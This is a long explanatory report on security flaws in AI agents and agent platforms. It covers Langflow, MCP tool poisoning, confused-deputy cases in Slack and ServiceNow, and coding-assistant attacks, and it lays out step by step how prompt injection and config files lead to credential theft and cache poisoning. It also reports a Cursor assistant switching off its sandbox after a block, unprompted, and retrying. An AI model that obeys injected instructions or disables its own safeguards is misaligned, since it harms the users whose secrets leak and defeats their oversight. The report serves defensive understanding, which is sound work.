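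Sherlock blames "users who deploy first and secure never", but also fast-moving open-source projects with immature security response. The record of delays supports his criticism of the projects. The Zero Day Initiative's requests went unanswered, and The Stack reports that the security company Tenable told the maintainers about CVE-2026-5027 in January 2026 and waited six months for a fix. The delay may have been shorter, since The Stack names 1.9.0 as the corrected version, and that version came out in April. Operators are also hard to blame for the default settings, which Langflow's makers chose. A beginner who followed the standard installation got a server without a login.

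A default setting undid a fix to the code-checking function. The function was supposed to tell users whether their Python was valid, but it executed parts of the code to do so. Version 1.3.0 put it behind a login in 2025. It still ran whatever a logged-in user sent, through version 1.10.0, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026). IBM acknowledged in a bulletin on 2 July 2026 that automatic login gave anyone who asked an administrator's token valid for a year. The login requirement therefore stopped nobody on a server with default settings. A second bulletin from that day, IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), treats the combination as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-9198.

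Turning off automatic login did not always secure a Langflow server. Langflow created a built-in administrator account with a publicly known password, and was supposed to remove it when an operator turned the feature off. In version 1.10.1 and earlier, the account remained if anyone had used automatic login before, according to *H3-2026-0055*, an advisory from the security company Horizon3.ai. Strangers could therefore still log in to a server whose operator had followed the advice to require passwords.

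A new feature can give attackers another way to reach code that an earlier fix protected. After CVE-2026-33017, Langflow had a guard that stopped public endpoints from running visitors' code. A newer endpoint, which lets agents call one another, did not use the guard, and IBM published this as another critical flaw, CVE-2026-19286. Each fix blocks one way of reaching the component that executes Python, but does not limit what that component can do.

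These mistakes are also hard to find automatically. Security scanners look for places where a program executes text as code. Levin points out that this produces many false alarms in Langflow, because executing users' code is its main feature. A useful scanner has to trace which of those places a stranger can reach. Depthfirst sells a system that does this, and used it to find CVE-2026-33017. Part of the rise in known flaws may therefore come from better searching. IBM published four Langflow flaws in a bulletin on 28 October 2026 and records for 29 more the next day.

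Two of those four flaws were critical and could be exploited without an account. One, CVE-2026-93680, resulted from an incomplete fix to automatic login. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) explains that earlier fixes had shortened the life of the administrator's token but still gave it to anonymous callers. The other, CVE-2026-110186, let attackers run code through the feature that offers Langflow's workflows as tools over MCP. A less severe flaw in the same bulletin let a user with few permissions get Langflow's built-in AI assistant to write a workflow component that ran commands on the server.

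Every Langflow release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 has these flaws, and only version 1.13.0 fixes them. It also turns automatic login off by default, which shifts some responsibility for that setting back to Langflow's developers. Version 1.12.0 introduced an optional sandbox for code. A sandbox that was always on would limit the damage if developers left another entry point unprotected, but it would also restrict what legitimate users can build.

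KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German news article of 3 November, reported no known attacks on the new flaws, but ready-made tools may lead to some. *Metasploit Ships Six Exploit Modules for Langflow* (Ferris, 2026) reports that Metasploit, a free collection of attack programs that both security testers and criminals use, gained six Langflow modules in October. Five of them cover critical flaws that allow remote code execution. A separate module for CVE-2026-93680 lists a server's tools without logging in but does not run code.

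Attackers can keep exploiting a flaw after it has been fixed, as long as servers running the old version stay online. Social media posts from November 2026, collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), describe an attack on a VulnCheck decoy through a flaw that Langflow had fixed in version 1.3.0, some nineteen months earlier. The attacker was looking for keys to AI services, and the attack came from an address that Microsoft had linked to a campaign run with AI agents.

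## What goes wrong when an agent acts through other agents, plug-ins or a shared platform?

An attacker who breaks into a Langflow server can copy its credentials and use them elsewhere. But attackers often don't need to steal credentials, because an agent will use its own for anyone who manages to direct it, making it a confused deputy. This is harder to prevent when a request passes through several programs before reaching the data, since each may check only the program before it.

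### A junior employee and the payroll database

Ben, a junior employee at an imaginary company, is allowed to see only his own salary in the payroll database. The company sets up an agent to answer employees' questions about pay. The agent logs in to the database with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. This account can read every salary because the agent has to answer everyone.

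1. Ben logs in to the company chat and asks the agent what his manager earns.
2. The model's output calls for the salary lookup, with the manager's name.
3. The lookup tool connects to the database under the service account. The database checks whether that account may read the manager's record, and it may.
4. The agent tells Ben the figure.

The chat service correctly verified Ben's identity, and the database correctly verified that the service account could read the record, but nothing checked whether Ben was allowed to read it. Ordinary code that the model cannot change should make that check between the model's request and the data. The lookup tool can refuse any record that Ben may not see, or it can connect with a token issued for Ben so that the database applies its usual rules. Either way, the tool has to take Ben's identity from his login, because if the model supplied it, Ben could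 tell the model that he was the head of payroll.

Private data can still leak despite this check. Suppose Ben sends the payroll office a note with hidden instructions to send him his manager's salary. When the head of payroll asks the agent to deal with new notes, the agent works with the permissions of someone allowed to see every salary.

| Setup | Ben asks for his manager's salary | The head of payroll has the agent process Ben's note |
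|---|---|---|
| Service account, no further check | Ben gets it | Ben gets it if the model follows the note |
| Service account, plus a rule in the prompt | Ben gets it if he can talk the model round | Ben gets it if the model follows the note |
| Lookup limited to what the person asking may see | The tool refuses | Ben gets it if the model follows the note |

To stop the note, the company would have to reduce the agent's permissions while it reads Ben's text or have a person approve what it sends.

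Service accounts can have too much access by default. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, took over one such account in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI systems. The account's default permissions gave the researchers access to data in the customer's project and to restricted source code in one of Google's own projects. Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the platform uses.

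### Two agents in Slack

Agents that employees were already using lacked the same check. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede's poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a month-long red-team exercise, in which testers attacked two agents in the workplace chat app Slack to find their weaknesses. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers. Such agents connect to email, GitHub, the video-call service Zoom and internal documents.

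The payroll problem appeared when agents acted through service accounts with too many permissions instead of the accounts of the employees who asked. In a variant of it, an agent leaked other people's Gmail and Zoom data in threads where several employees wrote. This can happen if an agent keeps one context for the whole thread, because whatever it fetched for one colleague is still there when the next one asks. Checking permissions at the lookup would not help, since the first colleague was entitled to the data. The agent would need to keep a separate context for each person or to keep private results out of shared threads.

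Employees also could not reliably cut an agent off. Access to GitHub continued after a user had explicitly disconnected it. Beede used prompt injection to extract part of a service account's credentials from an agent, which should be impossible if the model and its tools never have access to them. An agent also posted a complete phishing message to a channel that all staff could read, where it would have seemed to come from the company's own assistant. These flaws were demonstrated in two products, so we cannot infer from them how common such flaws are.

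### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can find and call one another when one cannot finish a task alone. Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, used this feature for a second-order prompt injection, in which an attacker stores instructions in a record and waits for an agent working for a user with greater privileges to read them. This is similar to the example of Ben's note, but it involves a second agent.

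Three default settings made the attack possible. The available models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team, and each team's agents could discover every other published agent on the team.

In the test, a user who could create tickets, but couldn't read other people's, wrote instructions into a ticket's description. An administrator then had a ticket-sorting agent process it. Now Assist used a second agent, which could edit records, to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. The agents had the administrator's permissions because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the conversation. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to make a user an administrator and to email data out.

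ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that this behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. It had treated BodySnatcher, the impersonation flaw (CVE-2025-12420), as an error and fixed it. Costello partly agreed about agent discovery, telling The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options", but he also called the discovery alarming.

In ServiceNow's favour, the agents respected the permissions of the user they served, and customers control the settings. But customers often did not realize that their agents shared a team, so many never chose this arrangement. An administrator who asks an agent to sort a ticket has not asked it to copy another one, even if their permissions allow it.

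Costello recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams and requiring human approval for tools that change records or send email. He says the attack succeeds only if tools run without such approval. His employer, AppOmni, had a commercial interest in the subject. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product that blocks these attacks (AppOmni, 2025).

### Plug-ins that speak MCP

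The lamp shop's coding assistant reads bug reports through MCP. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as one that lists bug reports. An MCP client inside the assistant fetches the list of tools and passes their descriptions to the model, which uses them to choose a tool. By July 2026, developers were downloading the toolkits for building MCP servers and clients more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

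A malicious server can carry out prompt injection by adding instructions to its tool descriptions, an attack known as tool poisoning. The model receives a tool's description whether or not anyone uses the tool, so the text attached to a weather tool could influence how the model handles email. A client cannot simply reject descriptions that contain instructions, because they are meant to tell the model how to use the tool.

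Legitimate tools can also leak data. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers connected the Claude Desktop app to GitHub's official MCP server, using an account with one public code project and several private ones. They posed as a stranger and filed a bug report on the public project with instructions hidden in it. When the account's owner asked Claude to look at the open reports, it read the private projects and published information from them in a proposed change to the public one. The leak included the owner's salary and plans to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but the researchers point out that many users choose to always allow the calls.

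Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* identifies this as a case of the lethal trifecta, with a single plug-in supplying all three parts. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub cannot fix the problem on its server, because the server did what an authorized user asked. It recommends a rule that limits an agent to one project per session. AuthZed, which sells authorization software, puts more blame on the access token, which covered all the owner's projects. A token for the public project alone would have left nothing private to steal, but the owner would then need another token for private work. Invariant's rule avoids the need for a second token, and Invariant sells software that enforces the rule.

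A token that several servers accept causes a separate problem. If the lamp shop's coding assistant sent its bug-tracker token to another MCP server, that server's operator could read the shop's bug reports. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) therefore requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them and forbids passing a client's token to another service. If a server does pass it on, the other service's logs may show the wrong program as the source of the request, and limits designed for one service may not apply.

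The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guide explains how a confused deputy can also arise during login. Suppose an MCP server connects many assistants to a calendar service but uses a single identity there for all of them. The user approves the connection once, and the browser remembers it. An attacker then registers their own program with the MCP server and sends the user a link. The calendar service recognizes the earlier approval and grants access to the attacker's program without a new prompt. To prevent this, the MCP server itself has to get the user's approval for each new program.

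#### Asana and mcp-remote

A server shared by many customers must also keep their data separate. Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 and discovered on 4 June that the server could show one customer's data to another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that about 1,000 customers were affected and that the exposed data could include tasks, comments and uploaded files. The data a user could see depended on that user's permissions, according to UpGuard (2025).

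Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June. In its status updates, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), it described this as maintenance and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. Lyons noted in The Register that the incident report did not explain the coding error. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* infers that the leak lasted a month, which assumes the bug was there from launch. The bug exposed the data without an outside attack, and no theft has been proven.

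CVE-2025-6514 was a flaw in mcp-remote, a helper program that assistants such as Claude Desktop use to reach MCP servers on the internet. When a server requires a login, it sends the address of its login page, and mcp-remote opens that page in the browser. A malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run a command instead. JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025) scores the flaw 9.6 out of 10 for severity. Code editors carry a related risk, because files in a project can change their MCP settings.

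BeyondMachines reports that mcp-remote had more than 437,000 downloads, though this is not the number of vulnerable users. Intruder's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) records that version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. CISA's entry, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists no exploitation, but CISA made it 24 minutes after the record appeared.

#### How the protocol's rules have changed

The maintainers have revised the authorization rules three times since the GitHub demonstration. The June 2025 revision made clients name the server they want a token for, so that a malicious server cannot obtain one that works on other servers (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In November, the maintainers added a way to ask users for wider permissions in steps (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

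The third revision took effect on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires clients to check which login service sent a response, if the response names one, and never to reuse one login service's credentials with another. This addresses attacks in which a malicious login service tricks a client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), these attacks are more common with MCP because one client often deals with many servers.

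The July revision also removed sessions, the protocol's way of linking a series of requests. A server that needs to remember something between requests, such as a shopping basket, now gives the model an identifier to send back. Anyone who guesses the identifier could open the basket, so the security guide forbids servers to accept the identifier as proof of identity and advises them to tie it to the logged-in user.

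The guide now bans the unsafe way of opening login addresses that caused the mcp-remote flaw. Its rule about tying stored data to a verified user guards against one kind of mix-up between customers, but people outside Asana don't know what the company's error was, so they can't tell whether the rule would have helped there. The GitHub attack would still work under these rules, because the token was valid and its owner was entitled to the data.

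The Agentic AI Foundation, which houses MCP, says the July changes make established login practices explicit and introduce no fundamentally new concepts. Tigera, a security company, objects in *MCP's Auth Hardening* that the rules still don't cover authorization of each request or whom an agent is acting for. In the payroll example, the rules would ensure that the token was meant for the payroll server, but the company would still have to check whether Ben may see his manager's record. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorization optional for servers.

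### One editor, every chatbot

Companies use Google's Dialogflow CX to build support chatbots. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) showed that someone with permission to edit one chatbot could take over others in the same project, Google's unit for grouping a customer's cloud resources.

1. The attacker obtains an account that may edit one chatbot's playbook, which guides its conversations. A playbook can include Code Blocks, short programs in Python.
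2. Google runs the Code Blocks of every chatbot in the project in one shared environment. The attacker's code can change that environment's own files, including the one that executes everybody's Code Blocks.
3. The attacker replaces this file with an altered version, then restores the original Code Block so that the editing page looks normal.
4. The altered file runs whenever a customer writes to any of the affected chatbots. It can copy the conversation to an outside server or show a false request to log in again.

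The shared environment could also reach the open internet, even if the customer had set up Google's controls to stop data leaving the project. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack never touched the model, so a prompt injection filter would not have stopped it. The attacker needed an account with editing rights, which limits the threat to insiders and people who have stolen an employee's login.

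Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June. Google told Axios that it had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers did not have to act (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). Varonis knew of no attacks either, but it advises customers to review past playbook changes and says Google recommends this too. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence that none took place, because the customer's logs did not record the replaced file.

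Google had already fixed two other Dialogflow CX flaws that let people exceed their permissions. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one, fixed in February 2025, that could give a developer with rights over a single agent access to the whole project. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-4764* describes the other, fixed in March 2026, which could potentially let a user with certain roles take over a project by importing a malicious playbook.

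### An agent built by a phishing link

ChatGPT's workspace builder creates agents from a conversation. The user describes a task, connects services such as Outlook or Slack, decides which actions need approval, and publishes the agent. Zenity Labs, a security company's research team, found that one click on a link could complete all these steps, an attack it called AgentForger.

The link contained a prompt, which the builder ran when the page opened, as Copilot did in the Reprompt attack. The victim had to be logged in, have access to the builder and have previously connected at least one service. Because the victim had already authorized those services, no new consent screen appeared. In the demonstration, the builder created an agent, attached the victim's email account, turned off the approval requirement for email actions and published the agent. It also ran the agent in preview mode,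 which used the victim's real accounts.

Reprompt lasted as long as a Copilot session, but the forged agent ran on a schedule. Every five minutes it checked the victim's inbox for messages from the attacker, carried out the tasks in them and emailed back the results. The attacker could give it new work without another click.

Zenity reported the flaw to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. Zenity mentions no real victims. It names two causes. A link could run a prompt by itself, and the prompt that built the agent could also switch off the agent's approvals. Stopping links from running prompts would not fix the second cause. If changing the approval settings required a separate confirmation from the user, an attacker who found another way to get text into the builder would still have to persuade the victim to turn the safeguard off.

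## How can a coding assistant be turned against the developer who uses it?

Attackers have been able to use text to switch off the approvals of some coding assistants, as in Zenity's AgentForger demonstration. An assistant runs under the developer's account, so it can read source code and stored keys, and use the command line to install programs, delete files or send data to another computer.

Vendors limit this by requiring the developer's permission at two points. When first opening a project, the developer chooses whether to trust the folder, a step known as workspace trust. Later, the developer approves commands before the assistant runs them and, in some products, changes to files before it makes them. Developers can usually switch off the later approvals. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on the company's assistant, Copilot, and could reliably trick even the most resistant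 model he tried, Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. He concluded that users had to keep watching what the model did.

### An assistant that switches off its own approvals

Copilot works inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In the flaw CVE-2025-53773, the setting that controlled approvals was in a file Copilot could edit. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's account, describes the attack.

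1. The attacker hides instructions in something Copilot will read, such as a source code file, a web page or a bug report.
2. The developer asks Copilot about that material. The model follows the instructions and adds a line to the project's settings file. Copilot doesn't ask first, because it may write to any file in the project folder without approval.
3. The new line turns on an experimental feature that approves every action, and it takes effect at once.
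4. Copilot runs the attacker's command without asking. In the demonstration the command only opened the calculator, but it could have installed malware.

Copilot treated editing a project file as harmless and running a command as risky. The attack worked because one of the project files controlled whether Copilot had to ask before taking risky actions. The researcher warned that other files in the project folder could cause the same problem. For example, if a developer uses two assistants, one might rewrite the other's list of permitted commands.

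Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in August. Two other researchers also found it. The flaw counts as demonstrated rather than exploited because the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025), includes a CISA entry dated 13 August 2025 that lists no exploitation.

An assistant may also remove a safeguard without being told to. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test of Cursor, a code editor built around an AI assistant. A web page hid a command for the assistant behind a harmless-looking button, and the developer approved the command with one keypress. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command. The assistant then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Cursor has since fixed the flaw.

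### Project files that run commands

Some attacks work through a project's configuration files and need no prompt injection. Software projects often include these files to give everyone on a team the same tools, and some of them name commands for the assistant to run. A developer who downloads a stranger's project also gets the stranger's configuration. On a shared project, any colleague who can change the code can usually change the configuration too.

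Cursor's settings for MCP servers contain each server's name and the command that starts it. Cursor asked the developer to approve each new server but tied the approval to the name alone, a flaw recorded as CVE-2025-54136. In *CVE-2025-54136*, Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed how an attacker with access to a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor ran the replacement without asking, and ran it again every time the colleague opened the project. Since version 1.3, released on 29 July 2025, Cursor has asked for approval again after any change to these settings, even an added space.

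Aim Security, which discovered EchoLeak, found another flaw in Cursor, CVE-2025-54135, that also let attackers run code. Its severity score was 8.5, compared with 7.2 for the other Cursor flaw. According to Tenable, nobody exploited either flaw before it was disclosed.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three related flaws they found in Anthropic's Claude Code. The last, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the developer's API key, which Anthropic uses to identify and bill a customer.

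1. The attacker publishes a project whose settings file changes the address to which Claude Code sends its requests.
2. A developer downloads the project and starts Claude Code in its folder. The trust question appears.
3. Before the developer answers, Claude Code sends several requests to prepare the session. They go to the attacker's address, and each one contains the API key.
4. The attacker uses the key at the developer's expense. The key also gives access to files that colleagues have stored in the same shared workspace on Anthropic's servers.

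In CVE-2025-59536, a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers. Claude Code started these servers as soon as it opened, and in the researchers' test the calculator appeared on top of the trust question before it had been answered. The remaining flaw involved hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set moments. Hooks ran as soon as the developer agreed to trust the folder, although the question implied that Claude Code would ask again before executing anything.

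Anthropic fixed all three flaws between August and December 2025. Claude Code now waits for the developer's answer before it contacts a server or starts a project's MCP servers. Anthropic only made the warning about hooks clearer, so they still run if the developer accepts it. Check Point demonstrated the flaws but mentions no attacks that used them.

Similar errors kept appearing in 2026. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that in September the security company Manifold disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding assistants. All involved Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their code. The assistants run Git in the background to see which files have changed, and a project's Git settings can make Git start another program. That program ran outside the assistant's sandbox and without approval,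 in some cases before the developer had answered the trust question.

The attacker has to deliver the project as a complete folder, for instance in an archive or on a shared drive, because an ordinary download through Git does not copy these settings. Four of the eight flaws had no fix when Manifold published them. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed the same kind of flaw in its assistant Codex and credited three unrelated groups of researchers with finding it.

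A November 2025 version of Claude Code stopped running Git before the trust question, but Manifold found that the old behaviour had returned in a June 2026 version. Anthropic soon fixed it again. VS Code had a similar flaw in 2021, before it had an AI agent.

### A support ticket that reaches a developer's laptop

In the lamp shop, the developer pasted a customer's odd email into a bug report. Many companies automate that step. At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, researchers from Zenity demonstrated an attack on developers who had connected Cursor to Jira, a program for tracking bugs and tasks. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter published that week, outlines the attack.

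1. The attacker looks for a support address that turns incoming emails into Jira tickets. The researchers found hundreds.
2. The attacker sends a support request that contains instructions for a coding assistant, and Jira stores it as an ordinary ticket.
3. A developer asks Cursor to look at tickets. Cursor fetches the text through an MCP server.
4. The model follows the instructions. Cursor collects credentials from the developer's computer and sends them to the attacker.

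The attacker needs no account at the company and no access to its code. The attack resembles the one on GitHub's MCP server, except that Cursor can read files on the developer's laptop, while that server could only open projects on GitHub.

Cursor called this a known issue and closed the report. It advised users to review every MCP server before installing it, connect only servers that draw on trusted content, and list files for the assistant to ignore. Limiting connections to trusted content is hard with a bug tracker, which exists largely to collect reports from outsiders. Listing files to ignore limits the damage, but the developer has to know where all the secrets are.

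Web pages can carry the same kind of instruction. The Hacker News (2025) describes a demonstration in which a malicious page made Google's code editor Antigravity collect credentials and private code. Antigravity then sent them out by opening a website in its built-in browser.

### Old editor features with a new user

The security researcher Ari Marzouk, one of the people who found the Copilot flaw, spent six months looking for similar problems in other products. In December 2025 he published more than 30 flaws under the name IDEsaster, after IDE, the term for a code editor with built-in development tools. The flaws affected Cursor, Windsurf, Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, JetBrains' Junie and others, and 24 had received CVE numbers.

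Marzouk combined a prompt injection that steers the model, a tool that the assistant can use without approval, and an ordinary feature of the underlying editor that the tool's result triggers. One such feature checks settings files for mistakes. A file can give the web address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain, and the editor downloads the schema automatically. The assistant reads a secret, then writes a file that leaks it by making the editor contact the attacker's server. EchoLeak used image addresses in much the same way.

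Another feature lets developers tell the editor where to find a helper program, such as one that checks PHP code. The assistant changes this setting to point to a malicious program, which the editor then runs. The developer does not have to do anything, because many assistants are allowed by default to change files inside the project without asking.

These features did little harm when only developers wrote the files that control them, but an assistant can write the same files on a stranger's instructions. Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI editors overlook this: "They treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years."

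The number of flaws overstates the number of different problems, because a single technique could receive a separate CVE number in each product, as the schema technique did in Cursor, Roo Code and Junie. More importantly, some techniques worked on every AI editor Marzouk tested. A vendor that fixes only its own assistant can therefore remain exposed through an editor it did not write. These were demonstrations, and the article mentions no attacks on developers.

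### How often the attacks succeed

In an early large measurement, *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hid 314 different attacks in rule files, which tell an assistant about a project's conventions and which developers often copy from the internet. Each attack tried to make the assistant run a malicious command while it tidied up the project's code. The researchers tested Cursor and Copilot with automatic approval switched on, which they say is common among developers.

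When Cursor chose its own model, 67% to 84% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. On one project, tested with both editors and several models, the rate ranged from 41% for Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 83% for Cursor's automatic choice. An attack counted as successful even if the command did not finish, but a manual check found that about 90% of the successful attacks ran to completion. When the researchers removed the phrases that made a command look like a necessary part of the job, at most one attack in 20 succeeded.

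Those figures are out of date, since they describe models from mid-2025 with nobody checking their actions. *CARI* (2026) measured how much a commercial assistant adds to its model's own resistance to attack. It injected instructions into a minimal research agent and into commercial assistants running the same models, while they were working. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate was 98% in the minimal agent and 59% in Claude Code. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was 85% in the minimal agent and 61% in Codex.

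The averages combine very different results. In the two commercial products, attempts to add an attacker's SSH key, which would let the attacker log in later, never succeeded, while attempts to collect the computer's IP address always did. Attacks on these products failed most often when the instructions contained openly suspicious commands. The researchers could not tell from this whether the products had blocked the harmful act or only the suspicious wording.

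The developer's request can matter as much as the product. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted secret-stealing code in 20 real software projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs to do. They carried out 1,920 runs.

| What the developer asked for | Runs in which the secret was stolen |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
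| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Liu and colleagues had found that the developer's request made little difference. The two results are compatible, because an assistant may read a rule file whatever its task, whereas malicious code in a test file does nothing until somebody runs the test. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also expose the secret. The experiment therefore measures whether the assistant inspects unfamiliar code before running it, not whether it resists instructions hidden in text.

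Zhu and colleagues also gave the assistant explicit security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. It warned the user more often, but the thefts did not fall by a statistically significant amount. The warning often came after the code had run. OpenCode and Claude Code showed the same pattern across tasks, though attackers succeeded most often against Codex.

The newest models do better against attacks that people have already tried. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents* (2026) collected 43 attempts from GitHub and replayed them on five current models with simulated tools. The attacks failed against four of the models, but the fifth, a small, fast model, followed about one in five. Most of the successful attacks targeted agents that automatically sort incoming bug reports, rather than assistants on a developer's laptop.

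This is encouraging, but the test is weaker than the others. Each model faced each attack only once, and Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. The attacks were also fixed in advance, while an attacker can keep rewriting an instruction until the latest model follows it.

### Who is responsible after a developer trusts a folder?

Vendors often reject reports of such attacks because the developer had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic gave this answer to the security company Wiz in February 2026. Wiz's *GhostApproval* describes a flaw in six assistants involving symbolic links, which are files that point to another file. A malicious project contained a link that looked like a settings file but pointed to the list of SSH keys that grant access to the developer's computer. The project included instructions for the assistant to add a line to the apparent settings file. If the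 developer approved what looked like a small settings change, the attacker could log in.

In Claude Code, the model's written reasoning identified the real file, but the approval prompt showed only the name of the link. Anthropic replied that the attack was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against. It reasoned that the decision was the user's, because the user had trusted the folder and then approved the edit.

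There is a good case for this position, since developers ran strangers' code long before AI assistants existed and no vendor can inspect every project for them. Teams also want shared settings to work without a series of questions. Wiz answered that people can consent only to what they have been told. A developer who approves a change to the project's settings has not agreed to let a stranger log in.

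Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw Wiz reported. By 8 July 2026, when Wiz published its findings, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix. Claude Code now also warns about such links. Anthropic said it had added the warning nine days before Wiz's report, but Wiz lists a later version in its table of affected products. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

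The vendors' argument does not cover attacks that run before the developer answers the trust question. Vendors generally fix the flaws that allow these attacks, though they don't always acknowledge them much. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Pre Trust* that Cursor fixed one such flaw within three days and then closed the bug report as "informative".

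The harder cases depend on what the developer sees when asked to trust a project folder. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* examined command-line versions of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and Copilot. All four start the MCP servers defined in a project as soon as the developer trusts the folder, so a malicious project can run code after one keypress. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* compares the trust prompts. Gemini's prompt lists the servers by name, Cursor's mentions MCP in general terms, and Copilot's does not mention it. Claude Code used to warn about the servers and offer to trust the folder without them, but Anthropic removed that option. All four prompts preselect "trust" as the answer.

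The dispute continued in the autumn. The company Forever Security studied the browsers built into five coding tools, which let an assistant preview a website it is building. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a file from a malicious project could read other files on the developer's computer after one click. According to Zorz, Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports and pointed to the trust question, though Anthropic accepted a report that another company filed a day later. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October 2026.

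Gal Weizman, who wrote up Forever's research, says an assistant is unusable in a folder that the developer has not trusted, so "everyone just hits 'Trust'". He concludes that the trust prompt gives users no protection. That goes too far for products that do wait for an answer, because a suspicious developer can still refuse. But refusing means giving up the assistant, even for a developer who only wants its help inspecting a stranger's project. A restricted mode that let the assistant read the files without running anything from them would meet that need.

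## How do coding agents in build pipelines leak secrets and spread tampered software?

A developer at a laptop can refuse to trust a stranger's project, but a coding agent in a build pipeline usually runs unattended, and a stranger can often trigger it.

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and the discussion about it. Anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or a request) in a public repository. They can also change a copy of the code and submit the change as a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

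GitHub Actions runs a project's automated jobs. Maintainers list the jobs and their triggers in workflow files. A trigger can be a new issue, a comment, a pull request or a scheduled time. When a trigger occurs, GitHub starts a runner, usually a temporary machine, and gives it the code and credentials that the workflow specifies. According to Microsoft (2026), the credentials can include a token for acting on the repository, keys to cloud services and AI models, and tokens for publishing packages, the finished software that other people install. Many of these credentials are in environment variables, like the keys on Langflow servers.

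By default, GitHub withholds these secrets from jobs started by a pull request from an outsider's copy of the repository, because such a job may run the outsider's code. Some maintainers override this. A job started by an issue runs the maintainers' own workflow and can use secrets by default. Access to secrets was less dangerous when jobs ran fixed commands, but many projects now have an agent sort new issues or review pull requests, so a stranger's words can influence which commands run.

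Microsoft found people trying this in public repositories. In a copy of a large documentation project, somebody filed a feature request with step-by-step instructions for the project's AI bot to hide code in a page. The code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The bot prepared the change, but a maintainer or another automated job would still have had to accept it. Microsoft thinks the person was using the copy to test attacks.

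### How an issue title could compromise Cline

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with five million installations, according to its makers. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an agent to sort new issues and give a first answer. The agent was Claude, running through Claude Code Action, Anthropic's ready-made component for GitHub workflows. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could run commands on the runner.

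The triage job had only an Anthropic key and a GitHub token with limited permissions. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to a different job, which released a trial version every night. But all jobs on a project's main branch share a cache, where GitHub stores downloaded software libraries for later jobs to reuse. In *Clinejection* (2026), Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains how an attacker could use this cache to get from the triage job to the publishing job.

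1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title. The workflow copies the title into the agent's prompt.
2. The model follows the instructions and installs what appears to be a helper program. The installation runs the attacker's code, which the model never gets to inspect.
3. The code fills the cache with junk. It cannot overwrite the existing entries, but GitHub deletes the least recently used ones when a cache grows beyond 10 gigabytes. The code then saves tampered libraries under the names that the nightly job looks for.
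4. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads the tampered libraries. They run the attacker's code again, this time on a runner that has the publishing tokens.

Khan tested the injection on a copy of the repository, and Claude ran his code in every attempt. The third step had become much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began clearing oversized caches immediately instead of once a day. An attacker can now replace the entries within minutes.

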